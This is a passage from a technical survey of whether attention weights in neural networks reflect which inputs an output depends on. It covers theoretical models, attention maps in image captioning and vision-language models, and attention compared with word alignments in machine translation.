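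Barnfield and colleagues followed the first two steps of gradient descent on their detection task, starting with all parameters at zero, so that attention weighted every token equally. In the first step, the output part of the model learns something about the signal from these plain averages. The query turns towards the signal only in the second step. Marion and colleagues saw a similar order in their experiments, where the value direction aligned much faster than the key direction. If the learning rates are poorly chosen, the second step can turn the query away from the signal, so that the relevant tokens get less weight than the noise. If the alignment is too weak, attention can have a higher error than a linear classifier.

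### Several relevant tokens

When an output depends on several tokens, the weights can stop being probabilities even if the layer solves the task perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, study a task in which each input comes with a list of *q* positions and the output is the average of the tokens at those positions. They proved that gradient descent on the exact average error trains a one-layer transformer to solve it. Throughout training, in the simplest version of their model, each listed token among *T* tokens has the weight

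$$\frac{1}{q + (T - q)e^{-C}}$$

where *C* starts at zero and grows. With 200 tokens and three listed positions, the weight on each listed token is 0.005 at the start, 0.23 when *C* reaches 5, and 0.33 when it reaches 10.

In single-location regression, a weight of 0.33 on each of three tokens would reflect uncertainty about which one determines the output. Here it means that the output certainly depends on all three, each contributing a third. A plot of the weights looks the same in both cases, so reading it correctly requires knowing how many tokens the output depends on.

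Wang and colleagues proved that, for this task, an ordinary fully connected network needs at least *Td* units in its first layer to approximate the answer well, where *T* is the number of tokens and *d* is the number of values per token. Their experiments used 200 tokens of five numbers each, which would require at least 1,000 units. By contrast, the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. After training on sequences of 200 tokens, their model also worked on sequences of up to 400 if training used freshly drawn random position codes. With fixed codes, it still made errors on the longer sequences.

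*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) generalizes the task by letting the output be any function of the *q* tokens, with the average as a special case. The weights can then indicate at most which tokens the model retrieved. For example, if the output is the difference between two tokens, equal weights on both do not show that one is subtracted from the other.

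In the detection task, some inputs, like the healthy tissue slides, contain nothing relevant. The derivation above still gives the right weights for positive inputs if each contains exactly one signal token. But these weights are probabilities that assume a signal is present, so they don't show how likely it is that the input contains one.

### Where the probability reading breaks down

The derivation also assumed that tokens are independent. Suppose the noise in the scores drifts slowly along the sequence. A score of 2 between neighbors that score 0 is then good evidence of a relevant token, while a score of 2 between neighbors that score 1.9 is probably just drift. Softmax gives both tokens the same weight because it doesn't consider which scores are adjacent. An encoder that mixes neighboring tokens into each annotation could correct the scores, but the weights would then apply to those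 mixtures rather than to individual tokens.

The linear marker is easier to replace. If the tokens are independent, the posterior is a softmax of the logarithm of how much more likely each token is to be relevant than irrelevant, given its content. For the normal distributions above, this score is a linear function of the projection on $k^*$. In the mosaics, the score would have to separate cars, planes and birds from frogs and ships, which no single direction in pixel space is likely to do. A scoring network that learned the right function would recover the probabilities, but one limited to a single direction would give the wrong weights even with unlimited data.

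The theorem also covers only one layer. When layers are stacked, later ones receive vectors that already combine several tokens, so the probability at a position is no longer the probability that the original word there is relevant.

Marion and colleagues acknowledge that independent tokens and a single relevant token are simplifications. Their argument depends just as much on the output being a number, the layer adding up values without further processing, and training minimizing squared error. Image classifiers and language models usually produce probabilities instead. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, points out that even a correct posterior average may not contain enough information to predict the next token. For example, the average is 0 both when the values 1 and −1 get equal weight and when a token with the value 0 gets full weight. The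 part of the model that turns this average into a prediction cannot distinguish the two cases, although the first calls for an even split between opposite answers and the second may call for a confident third answer.

Deng and colleagues describe the problem as soft attention averaging the tokens and then making one prediction from the result, while the correct calculation makes a prediction from each token and then averages the predictions. The two calculations agree if one token has all the weight or if the step from token to prediction is linear. Otherwise, the gap between them depends on how sharply that step curves.

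Suppose two tokens are equally likely to be relevant. The first alone would give "positive" a probability of 0.998, and the second alone would give it 0.119, so the correct answer is their average, 0.56. A standard classifier represents 0.998 and 0.119 as internal values of 6 and −2. Soft attention with equal weights averages these values to 2, which the classifier converts into a probability of 0.88. To output 0.56 from the same internal values, the layer would have to give the first token a weight of 0.28. Training that rewards accurate predictions would favor that weight, even though the first token's true probability of being relevant is 0.5.

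## Image captioning: does attention find the object being named?

Single-location regression has one relevant token per input by design. A photograph may not have a single relevant region, but captioning is one of the tasks where it seems most natural for an output to depend on a small part of the input. A captioning model writes one word at a time, and a word like "dog" usually depends on the region that contains the dog. People can also mark that region by hand, so researchers can compare the attention weights with the object's real location.

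### Words without a region of their own

The assumption fits some words in a caption much better than others. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, point out that a model needs little or no information from the image to produce "the" or "of". Some words that seem visual are also predictable from the caption so far, such as "sign" after "behind a red stop" or "phone" after "talking on a cell". A photograph of a stop sign contains a region that determines the word "sign", so the assumption holds for the task, but a model can get the word right without using that region.

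The word "kitchen" describes a whole scene. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) automatically matched caption words to labelled objects, and their method linked "kitchen" to objects such as spoons and ovens. They decided that, for scene words, attention should be spread evenly over the whole image.

A relation such as "behind" depends on at least two objects and their positions, so neither object's region is enough on its own. A count depends on every instance and on the absence of any others. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) saw this problem in people, who answered questions about a blurred photograph by sharpening the parts they needed. Someone counting the players might sharpen an area with two of them, answer "two" and never uncover the third.

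### What the heat maps showed

Xu and colleagues' captioning model produces 196 weights for every word, which form a heat map for that word. Each weight fills a 16-by-16-pixel square on the map, but the annotation it applies to draws on a much larger area, which overlaps heavily with the areas of neighbouring annotations. The annotation for a bright square beside a dog may therefore still contain information about the dog.

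During training, a penalty also pushed the soft version of the model to cover the whole image. If $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight of patch *i* at word *t*, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{196} \Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

where λ sets its strength. It would be zero if every patch received a total weight of 1 over the whole caption. But the weights for each word sum to one, so a ten-word caption has a total of only 10 to share among 196 patches. Writing $s_i$ for the total that patch *i* receives, the sum works out as $196 - 20 + \sum_i s_i^2$. Only the last term depends on where the weights fall. It is 100 if one patch gets everything and about 0.5 if all patches end up with equal totals.

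The penalty therefore favors spreading weight across the whole photograph over the course of a caption, whatever objects the caption names. Xu and colleagues found that it improved their caption scores and led to richer descriptions. But some of the weight on the background may be there to reduce the penalty. The model can easily put such weight there while producing words like "of", since it barely needs the image for them.

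The maps leave out the gate on the visual input, which makes these words even harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues did notice that the weights emphasized objects more after they added the gate. Lu and colleagues gave their model an explicit alternative, called a visual sentinel, which it can attend to at each word instead of regions of the image. Their model set new records on COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs. This suggests that the sentinel is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model used it for the right words.

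For correct captions, Xu and colleagues printed maps in which the bright area covered the object named, such as a frisbee or a dog. They also printed maps for mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand". The hard-attention version wrote "donut" instead of "clock" for the same photograph. If the bright area covers the object in the woman's hand, a natural reading is that the model found the right place but misidentified the object.

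That reading is less convincing for another of their mistakes, "A man is talking on his cell phone while another man watches", where they highlighted the map for "phone". Lu and colleagues give almost the same example of a word that can be predicted from the words before it. Once the model had written "talking on his cell", it could probably add "phone" whether or not the photograph showed one. If so, the error happened several words earlier, and the map for "phone" cannot explain it.

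### Comparing the weights with marked boxes

A few printed maps can't show how often attention lands on the right object. Pandey and colleagues measured this for a model of the same type, using the boxes that people had drawn around 80 kinds of object in COCO. They linked caption words to these categories by hand, "boy" and "woman" to the category for people, for instance. Each time the model produced a linked word for an object in the photograph, they enlarged the weights α to the size of the image. They then compared them with a map *v* that was 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside. Their measure was the cosine of the angle between the two:

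$$\cos(\alpha, v) = \frac{\alpha \cdot v}{\|\alpha\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the weights are equal throughout the box and zero elsewhere, and 0 if they miss the box entirely. It averaged 0.54 for the model's weights, 0.43 when Pandey and colleagues set the 20 largest weights to 1 and the rest to 0, and 0.24 for 20 random patches. The researchers concluded that the weights align significantly with the object's location, even though the model had trained without any boxes.

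An average cosine of 0.54 is weak evidence that attention finds the object, because equal weights can score just as high. Suppose all *n* weights are equal and the box covers a share *p* of the image. The dot product is then *p*, the two lengths are $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\sqrt{pn}$, and the cosine is $\sqrt{p}$. These weights contain no information about the object, yet they score 0.5 when the box covers a quarter of the image and 0.54 when it covers 29 percent. Pandey and colleagues' example of a "bad attention model" gives weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to the quarters of an image whose object fills the first quarter. Its cosine is about 0.59, higher than the trained model's average.

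The score for random patches can be used to estimate roughly how large the boxes were. On average, 20 random patches out of 196 score $\sqrt{20/196}$, or 0.32, times $\sqrt{p}$. Assuming that each enlarged weight fills a plain square, a score of 0.24 implies that $\sqrt{p}$ averaged about 0.75. Equal weights would then have scored 0.75, well above the trained model.

This does not mean the model was worse than chance at finding objects, because the cosine also penalizes weights that cover only part of a box. If a dog's box covers 49 patches, a quarter of the image, and all the weight is on one patch of its head, the cosine is only 0.14. Weights spread evenly over the whole image would score 0.5.

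The fair comparison is between 0.43 for the model's top 20 patches and 0.24 for 20 random patches, because both maps weight their patches equally and differ only in where the patches are. The model's patches overlapped the box about 1.8 times as much as the random ones, so its attention did carry information about location. But the subject of a photograph is often near the center, so a fixed central blob might also beat random patches. A stricter control would use the weights for a different word in the same caption. If the map for "frisbee" matched the dog's box as well as the map for "dog" did, attention would be finding the interesting part of the photograph rather than the object being named.

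Liu and colleagues had earlier used a measure that avoids the cosine's problems. They added up the attention weight inside the box, so a map with all its weight on the dog's head scores 1, and a map with equal weights everywhere scores the fraction of the image that the box covers. They trained their own copy of Xu and colleagues' model and tested it on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, for which people had linked the noun phrases in captions to boxes.

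| Phrases tested | Equal weights | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written captions | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Model's own captions | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| of which small boxes | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| of which medium boxes | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| of which large boxes | 0.74 | 0.81 |

For the first row, they made the model produce the human captions word for word, which gave them 14,566 noun phrases before they discarded unusable ones. The other rows use 909 phrases that the model wrote itself and that also appeared in a human caption for the same photograph. Requiring a match excludes many of the model's mistakes, which may be one reason the gain over equal weights is larger in those rows.

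The small boxes are the most informative because equal weights put little weight inside them. The model put twice as much there, but three quarters of its weight still fell outside the box. Some of the weight outside may be harmless, given how much the annotations overlap. However, Liu and colleagues scored each phrase by its best word, which favors the model over equal weights, though they report that averaging over the words led to the same main conclusion.

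Photographs with more attention weight in the right boxes also had better captions. On BLEU-4, a measure of how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions, the best-aligned third scored 28.1 and the worst-aligned third 25.4. Object size could explain at least part of this difference, because large objects automatically receive more weight inside their boxes and are probably easier to describe. Training the attention weights on marked regions improved both the alignment and the captions, which is stronger evidence that the two are linked.

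### Attention and human judgment

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, so the relevant region depends on the question. Das and colleagues collected human attention maps for this task. They showed people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs, compared with 80.0 percent from the originals, so the sharpened regions were nearly sufficient, at least for people.

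To compare these maps with a network's weights, Das and colleagues ranked the 196 patches by attention in each map and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Maps from different people had an average correlation of 0.62. The attention maps of two question-answering networks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.26 with the human maps. A model that predicts where people look when they view a picture without a question reached 0.50.

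Much of that 0.50 came from favoring the center of the picture. An artificial map that favored the center had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, well above either network. Das and colleagues repeated the test without the human maps that correlated positively with this central map. The free-viewing model's correlation fell to −0.06, and the networks' fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. The networks' attention seemed to reflect the question, but only slightly.

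The measure may make the agreement look worse than it was. A rank correlation counts the order of two irrelevant patches as much as the order of the two most important ones. If a network put nearly all its weight on the right object, arbitrary differences among the tiny remaining weights could still lower its score. A network might also answer correctly from cues that people don't use, so a map with a low correlation looks implausible but may still be faithful.

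### Heads that locate objects in vision-language models

Vision-language models have since replaced recurrent captioning networks. A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. It can have more than a thousand attention heads, each with its own weights, so researchers now ask whether particular heads locate the object being named.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that three attention heads can be enough to locate a described object. They gave models a photograph and a description of one object in it, and recorded each head's attention weights from the last prompt token to each part of the image. They then looked for heads that put a large share of their weight on the image and concentrated it in compact areas. They kept the heads that did so most consistently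 across 1,000 examples, without using the bounding boxes that marked the objects' true locations.

To test the heads, the researchers combined the attention maps of the top three and drew a rectangle around the bright area. A rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. Equal attention weights would do badly because they would give a rectangle around the whole photograph, which is correct only if the true box fills at least half of it. With LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, the rectangles were correct for 86.5 percent of descriptions using the smaller version and 87.2 percent using the larger one. Shikra, which is similar in size to the smaller version but was trained to output boxes, scored 87.0 percent.

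Other heads produced much less useful maps. The average over all heads was noisy, and in a related test across ten models, performance dropped when Kang and colleagues used five heads instead of three. The larger model's accuracy also fell, from 87.2 to 67.4 percent, when they picked the heads with the most compact maps separately for each photograph, because a head can concentrate on the wrong thing. For "third from right" in a row of bananas, one of the good heads highlighted both the third and the fourth. That description is relational, so it can't be resolved by looking at any single region.

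These heads find an object that the user has already named. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied a case closer to captioning, where the model produces the description itself. They gave six-panel comic strips to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, and asked it about each panel in turn. They selected the 100 heads that put the most weight on the panel being asked about. When the model later described whole strips, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel in step with the text, while that of 100 random heads did not.

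Gandikota and Bau then forced the same heads to attend to one object's box in COCO photographs and asked the model what was there. It named the right kind of object 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 25.9 percent when they did the same to other heads. The success rate was lower for small objects, at 61.7 percent.

They found no comparable set of heads in the LLaVA models. On comic strips, redirecting the best heads made the larger LLaVA-1.5 describe the chosen panel at most 39.0 percent of the time, against 83.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Yet Kang and colleagues located 87.2 percent of objects from three heads in the same LLaVA model. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a head's attention weights can reveal where an object is even if redirecting them gives little control over what the model describes.

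Forcing heads to attend somewhere tests whether they can influence the output, not whether the model normally relies on them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested reliance by masking the 20 heads, about 2 percent of the total, that put the most weight on the correct object's box while the model was writing its answer. Across eleven models, accuracy at locating objects fell by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads made little difference. The models still wrote correctly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places, so masking had not just broken their ability to answer.

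The same heads mattered for counting, though less. Masking them lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on one counting test from 88.4 to 74.5 percent. *Counting Circuits* (2026) offers a possible reason why heat maps are of limited use for counts. It distinguishes heads that collect visual features of the objects from heads whose output encodes the number, and finds that the number heads attend less directly to the image. A map from a head that encodes "four" may therefore be little help in identifying which four objects the model counted.

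In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (October 2026), Kadir and Sonntag compared the two ways of finding heads on Qwen3-VL-8B. The top-20 lists from the gaze method and their version of the retrieval method had only two heads in common. They then varied the question, the images and the tokens whose attention counted, producing twelve sets of 100 heads. None of these sets steered the model's answers better than random heads from the same layers.

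The steering effect of single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, measured as the increase in the correct answer's probability when the heads attend to it rather than to a wrong answer. Kadir and Sonntag point out that Gandikota and Bau's control was a single random set, which could have been unusually weak. Kadir and Sonntag's own test used grids of four photographs and multiple-choice answers, and a pilot with gentler steering suggested that some of the selected sets do stand out. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim that the gaze heads are special but doesn't rule it out.

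The most important heads attended to the right object from the words of a request such as "Find the truck." Hiding the image from one set of these heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.13, whereas the average effect across 250 random sets was close to zero. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image also had no measurable effect. Heavy attention to an image is therefore poor evidence that the image is used, partly because some heads direct that attention to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content.

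In a further test, Kadir and Sonntag hid only one photograph in a grid of four from the selected heads. For the sets found with requests like "Find the truck", hiding the correct photograph lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.33 to 0.38 more than hiding another one. For the sets found with Gandikota and Bau's method, the difference was at most 0.004. That method selects heads because their attention follows the region being described, but this model can apparently answer such questions without them, perhaps because other heads supply the same information.

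## Machine translation: does attention find the words being translated?

The correct targets for attention are clearer in translation than in captioning. A sentence is already divided into words, and a bilingual reader can usually identify the source word for each word of a translation. "Cat" becomes *chat* in French almost regardless of the rest of the sentence. Researchers can therefore compare the attention weights with word alignments made by people or computed by older software.

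### One source word for each output word

Before neural networks, statistical translation systems had selective dependence built into them. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes the simplest version, IBM Model 1. Each word $f_j$ of one sentence is a translation of a single word in the other sentence, whose position $a_j$ is hidden. The model treats all alignments as equally likely in advance and multiplies the translation probabilities of the individual words:

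$$P(F, a \mid E) \propto \prod_j P(f_j \mid e_{a_j})$$

Here *F* and *E* are the two sentences and *a* is the alignment. Since each word has its own factor, the probability that $f_j$ came from position *i* is

$$P(a_j = i \mid F, E) = \frac{P(f_j \mid e_i)}{\sum_k P(f_j \mid e_k)}$$

The training data contain sentence pairs but no alignments, so the software alternates between estimating the alignments from the translation probabilities and estimating the translation probabilities from the alignments. Later models also learn a word's fertility, the number of words it tends to produce. The German *übermorgen*, for instance, produces the four words "the day after tomorrow". GIZA++, a 2003 program that combines several of these models, remained the standard to beat until about 2020.

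A word aligner has a large advantage over attention because it has both sentences. Given the output word *chat*, it can search the source for "cat". But a decoder has to compute its attention weights before it has chosen the output word, as Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*. If *chat* and *noir* are both still possible, the decoder must first select which source word to translate next.

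Many output words also depend on more than the source word they translate. The French for "the" is *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun. "It" becomes *il* or *elle* depending on the gender of a noun that may be far away. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, note that a verb's subject and object may determine which meaning it has. Sometimes the sentence doesn't contain the necessary information. On a shopping site, for example, "skin" needs one translation under make-up and another under phone accessories.

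Fixed expressions cause a different problem. German members of the European Parliament address their *Kolleginnen und Kollegen* (female and male colleagues), which the English version translates as "ladies and gentlemen". Once a decoder has written "ladies and", it needs almost no information from the German to predict "gentlemen". Similarly, in the caption "talking on his cell phone", the earlier words were enough to predict the last one.

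### The gains from the first attention model

Bahdanau and colleagues tested their attention model on translating 3,003 English news sentences into French. It scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the encoder-decoder without attention scored 17.82. Both had trained on sentences of up to 50 words. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the model without attention. The attention model trained on the longer sentences showed no drop in quality even on sentences of 50 words or more, whereas the model without attention deteriorated sharply.

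The new model also had a second encoder network that read the sentence backwards, so the comparison did not test attention alone. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, later removed only the attention from a recurrent model for Finnish and English, and its BLEU score fell from 15.9 to 8.2. Attention clearly helps, but long sentences remained a problem. Koehn and Knowles found that an English–Spanish attention model did worse than a statistical system on sentences of 60 or more tokens, and that its translations of sentences beyond 80 tokens were much too short.

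To show that the weights fall on the right words, Bahdanau and colleagues relied on four printed grids of weights, three of them for randomly selected test sentences. Better translations don't show this. In one grid, the model translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*. The weight fell on "Area" for *zone*, then on "Economic" for *économique* and "European" for *européenne*, which matches the reversed word order in French.

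In another grid, the model translates "the man" as *l'homme*. A conventional alignment links "the" to *l'* and "man" to *homme*. But choosing *l'* requires knowing the next word, and the model put weight on both "the" and "man" when it produced *l'*. Bahdanau and colleagues presented this as a strength of soft attention. It is also the first sign that a good explanation may differ from a good alignment, because *l'* depends on "man" but does not translate it.

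Li points out that the printed grids link "said" to the full stop almost as strongly as to *dit*, which no rule of French grammar explains.

### Attention against a word aligner

Koehn and Knowles compared attention with the output of fast-align, a statistical word aligner. They took translation models that the University of Edinburgh built for a 2016 competition and ran fast-align on each source sentence together with the model's own translation. Their first score was how often the most heavily weighted source word was the one fast-align chose. The second was the total weight on the words fast-align chose. They excluded output words for which fast-align found no counterpart from both scores.

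For five of the six translation directions between English and German, Czech or Russian, the word with the most weight matched the alignment in 72.5 to 78.0 percent of cases, and the aligned words received 59.7 to 65.0 percent of the weight. If the weights were equal, each word in a 30-word sentence would receive about 3 percent. Some of the disagreement must come from fast-align, which makes many mistakes.

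The sixth direction, German to English, had a match rate of 14.9 percent. In the example Koehn and Knowles printed, all the weights appeared to be off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. They had seen equally large mismatches with other training data, so the result was not due to a single failed training run.

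Tang and colleagues suspect that the encoder had passed the relevant information to neighboring positions, much as an encoder might copy "terrible" into the annotation of a full stop. If so, only the word labels on the attention grid would be wrong. Comparing the weights with an aligner's output cannot confirm this. Testing it would require replacing a source word and checking whether the output changes as expected from the shifted weights.

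### Nouns and verbs

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used alignments that people had drawn by hand for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They took the most heavily weighted source word for each English word and calculated the alignment error rate:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

*A* is the set of links taken from the attention weights, *S* contains the links that the annotators considered certain, and *P* contains all the links they considered possible, including the certain ones. A perfect alignment scores 0. The method is at a disadvantage because it gives every output word exactly one link, even if the word has several counterparts or none.

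Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent models. One computed its attention weights from scratch at each step and had an alignment error rate of 0.60. The other fed each attention result into the next step and had an error rate of 0.37. GIZA++ had an error rate of 0.31. The second model also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85 for the first. From these two models alone, one might conclude that better alignment produces better translation.

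The results for nouns and verbs don't fit that conclusion. In the better model, 68 percent of the weight fell on the aligned words when the output was a noun, but only 49 percent when it was a verb. Nouns had 1.1 aligned source words on average and verbs 1.2, so the number of aligned words can't explain the difference. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Closer agreement with the human alignment tended to go with better predictions for nouns, but only weakly for verbs.

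When translating verbs, the model put 16 percent of the attention that missed the verb's counterpart on adverbs and negations, and 9 percent each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. Ghader and Monz conclude that a model has to attend to these other words to translate a verb correctly. That is plausible, since German often splits a verb between an auxiliary and a participle at the end of the clause. But they did not remove the subject or the auxiliary to see whether the verb's translation changed. They also limited the vocabulary to the 30,000 most common words, which probably made rare nouns and names hard to predict however well the model attended to them.

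Punctuation is harder to defend as useful context. It received 14 percent of the stray weight for verbs, 16 percent for nouns and 28 percent for conjunctions.

### A full stop that stands for "no source needed"

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences but Largely Explain Model Predictions*, found that such weights have a function. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and tested it on the same 508 sentence pairs. Much of the decoder's attention to the source went to the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence marker, which are both uninformative. In the layer with the best alignments, attention to these two tokens accounted for 60.6 percent of the alignment errors.

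At each step, the decoder adds the result of attending to the source to a vector representing the translation so far. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the source tokens' value vectors and found that the end marker's were almost zero. If 90 percent of the attention weight falls on such a token, the other source tokens share only the remaining 10 percent, and the decoder depends mostly on what it has already written. The token that took on this role varied across five training runs, and in one it was the final punctuation mark.

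This attention sink has much the same effect as the gate in Xu and colleagues' captioning model, which could shut off information from the image. Readers can see the sink, but not the gate, in a plot of the attention weights if they know which value vectors are close to zero.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the source words and recorded how much the probability of each output word varied. They then did the same with the translation so far, to measure the model's reliance on each separately. "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, especially on "ladies". "By" depended mainly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". But the model predicted the first piece of the surname "Burtone" almost entirely from the source. The words that relied on the translation so far were also those for which the model attended to the end of the source sentence.

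The next table puts these results beside those of Ghader and Monz. The first column of figures gives the average share of attention weight on the aligned words in the recurrent model. The second gives the share of words for which the transformer put more than half its weight on the end tokens.

| Output word | Ghader and Monz: weight on aligned words | Ferrando and Costa-jussà: words attending mostly to end tokens |
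|---|---|---|
| Number | 73% | 7% |
| Noun | 68% | 24% |
| Adjective | 66% | 13% |
| Verb | 49% | 12% |
| Preposition | 47% | 49% |
| Pronoun | 45% | 14% |

Prepositions stand out in the second column, as expected, since the verb before them often determines which one is used. The rather high figure for nouns may be partly due to long words being split into several tokens, because the last pieces of these words also tended to have their attention weight on the end tokens. The low figure for verbs suggests that their loose alignment has a different cause, although the two columns come from different kinds of network.

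Ferrando and Costa-jussà also deleted the weights on the end tokens from the extracted tables and took the word with the next-highest weight instead. This reduced the alignment error rate from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, so the transformer often put its second-largest weight on the right word. It still aligned words poorly compared with GIZA++, which had an error rate of 21.0 percent.

The paper's title claims that the weights "largely explain" the predictions. The evidence best supports this claim for how much the model uses the source overall. It is weaker for which source word matters, and much of the detailed analysis concerns a single sentence. The paper does not test whether the source would have more influence if attention were forced away from the end marker in the running model.

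### Wrong alignments and wrong explanations

"Gentlemen" shows why alignment errors are not necessarily errors of explanation. An annotator would link the word to *Kollegen*, so a weight on the end marker counts as a mistake. But if the model produced "gentlemen" because it had just produced "ladies and", a weight on the end marker instead of the source words accurately reflects how the word was chosen. If the model had put all its weight on *Kollegen* while still relying on "ladies and", the weights would have matched the annotator's alignment but given a misleading explanation.

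The alignment error rate measures how closely attention matches the words that the reference alignment marks as correct, not which words the output depends on. The comparisons with the true segment in the mosaics have the same limitation.

The usual way of comparing attention with human alignments widens the gap further, because researchers force the decoder to follow the reference translation even where it would have produced other words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model, for example, would have begun one speech with "Mr", but the reference had "Commissioner". The weights computed for "Commissioner" can at best explain a word that the model would not have produced there.

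### Training attention to match an aligner

If poor alignment were simply a defect, correcting it should improve translation. Several groups tried this in 2016. Chen and colleagues ran GIZA++ on their training data and added a penalty for weights that disagreed with its alignments:

$$G = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i A_{ti}\log\alpha_{ti}$$

*T* is the number of output words, $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight on source word *i* at output word *t*, and $A_{ti}$ is the weight that GIZA++'s alignment assigns to the same pair. Training minimized a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary translation error. After training, the model could translate without the aligner.

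On product titles from eBay, guided training raised the BLEU score from 18.6 to as much as 20.9. On transcribed TED talks, it raised the score only from 23.4 to 23.8, and a second measure, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation, became slightly worse. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, reported that a similar penalty significantly improved both translation and alignment from Chinese to English. *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (2016) also trained attention on the output of conventional aligners, on the grounds that these aligners match words more accurately than attention does.

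Ghader and Monz offer an explanation for the mixed results. Product titles are full of names and numbers, and a single source word usually determines how each is translated. Ordinary speech contains more verbs, and forcing a verb's attention weights onto one source word may make the model lose useful information about subjects and auxiliaries.

Some of the gain on product titles may also have come from better copying, without any change in how the network chose its other words. Chen and colleagues replaced numbers and product codes with placeholders, then used the attention weights to decide which original item to put back in each place. They copied unknown words in the same way. A misplaced weight could therefore put the wrong product code into an otherwise correct translation.

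In *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) tried a penalty that pushed each source word's total attention over the whole translation towards its fertility, the model's estimate of how many target words it would produce. The penalty slightly improved alignment but consistently made translation worse. Tu and colleagues argue that a weight is not the proportion of a word that the model has translated, because each annotation also contains information about the rest of the sentence.

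They had more success giving the attention mechanism a running record of its past weights and training it on translation alone. This reduced two common mistakes, translating a word twice and leaving one out, and improved translation and alignment. The model could use the record where it helped, whereas the penalty imposed a pattern on every sentence.

Guided training is more clearly successful when alignment is the goal. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) reports an error rate of 16.0 percent for German–English, against 18.9 percent for GIZA++ run in one direction. The guided alignment layer can show which words correspond, but it has access to the entire translation, and a decoder working from left to right doesn't have the later words when it chooses each word.

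### Translation without an encoder

Annotations that mix several words could cause misplaced weights, and Tang and colleagues tested this by removing the encoder. Their decoder attended directly to the source words' embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before any context is added, combined with information about position. A weight on "cat" was then a weight on that word alone.

The transformer translated less well, with its BLEU score falling from 32.6 to 29.5 for German to English and from 20.9 to 18.5 for Chinese to English. The effect on alignment was small and inconsistent. The alignment error rate fell from 0.43 to 0.41 for German but rose from 0.43 to 0.46 for Chinese.

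Without an encoder, the weights were also more spread out. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the decoder compensating by gathering the context that an encoder would otherwise have supplied. A French article depends on its noun whether or not an encoder has combined the two words in advance. Mixing words in the annotations can make a weight hard to interpret, but if the annotations keep the two words separate, the decoder has to attend to both, and its weights will still differ from a word-by-word alignment.

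### Alignment inside large language models

Large language models usually have no separate encoder. The source sentence, the instruction to translate it and the translation so far form one sequence, and the model divides its attention among all of these tokens. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) nevertheless recovered accurate alignments from Gemma-4 E4B, an open model from Google. They built on Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that a small set of attention heads in such models tracks which source words correspond to which output words.

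Fuxa and Macháček used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to align sample translations. They scored each of Gemma's 336 heads by how often its largest weight within the source sentence fell on the aligned token, and kept the best eight for each language pair.

| Translation from English into | Best eight heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
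| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

These scores measure agreement with GPT-5-mini rather than with human annotators, but they are high enough to be useful. Fuxa and Macháček built a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The model drafts a few words ahead, and the system discards the draft from the point where attention moves past the words received so far. This only requires the weights to indicate which part of the source each draft word corresponds to.

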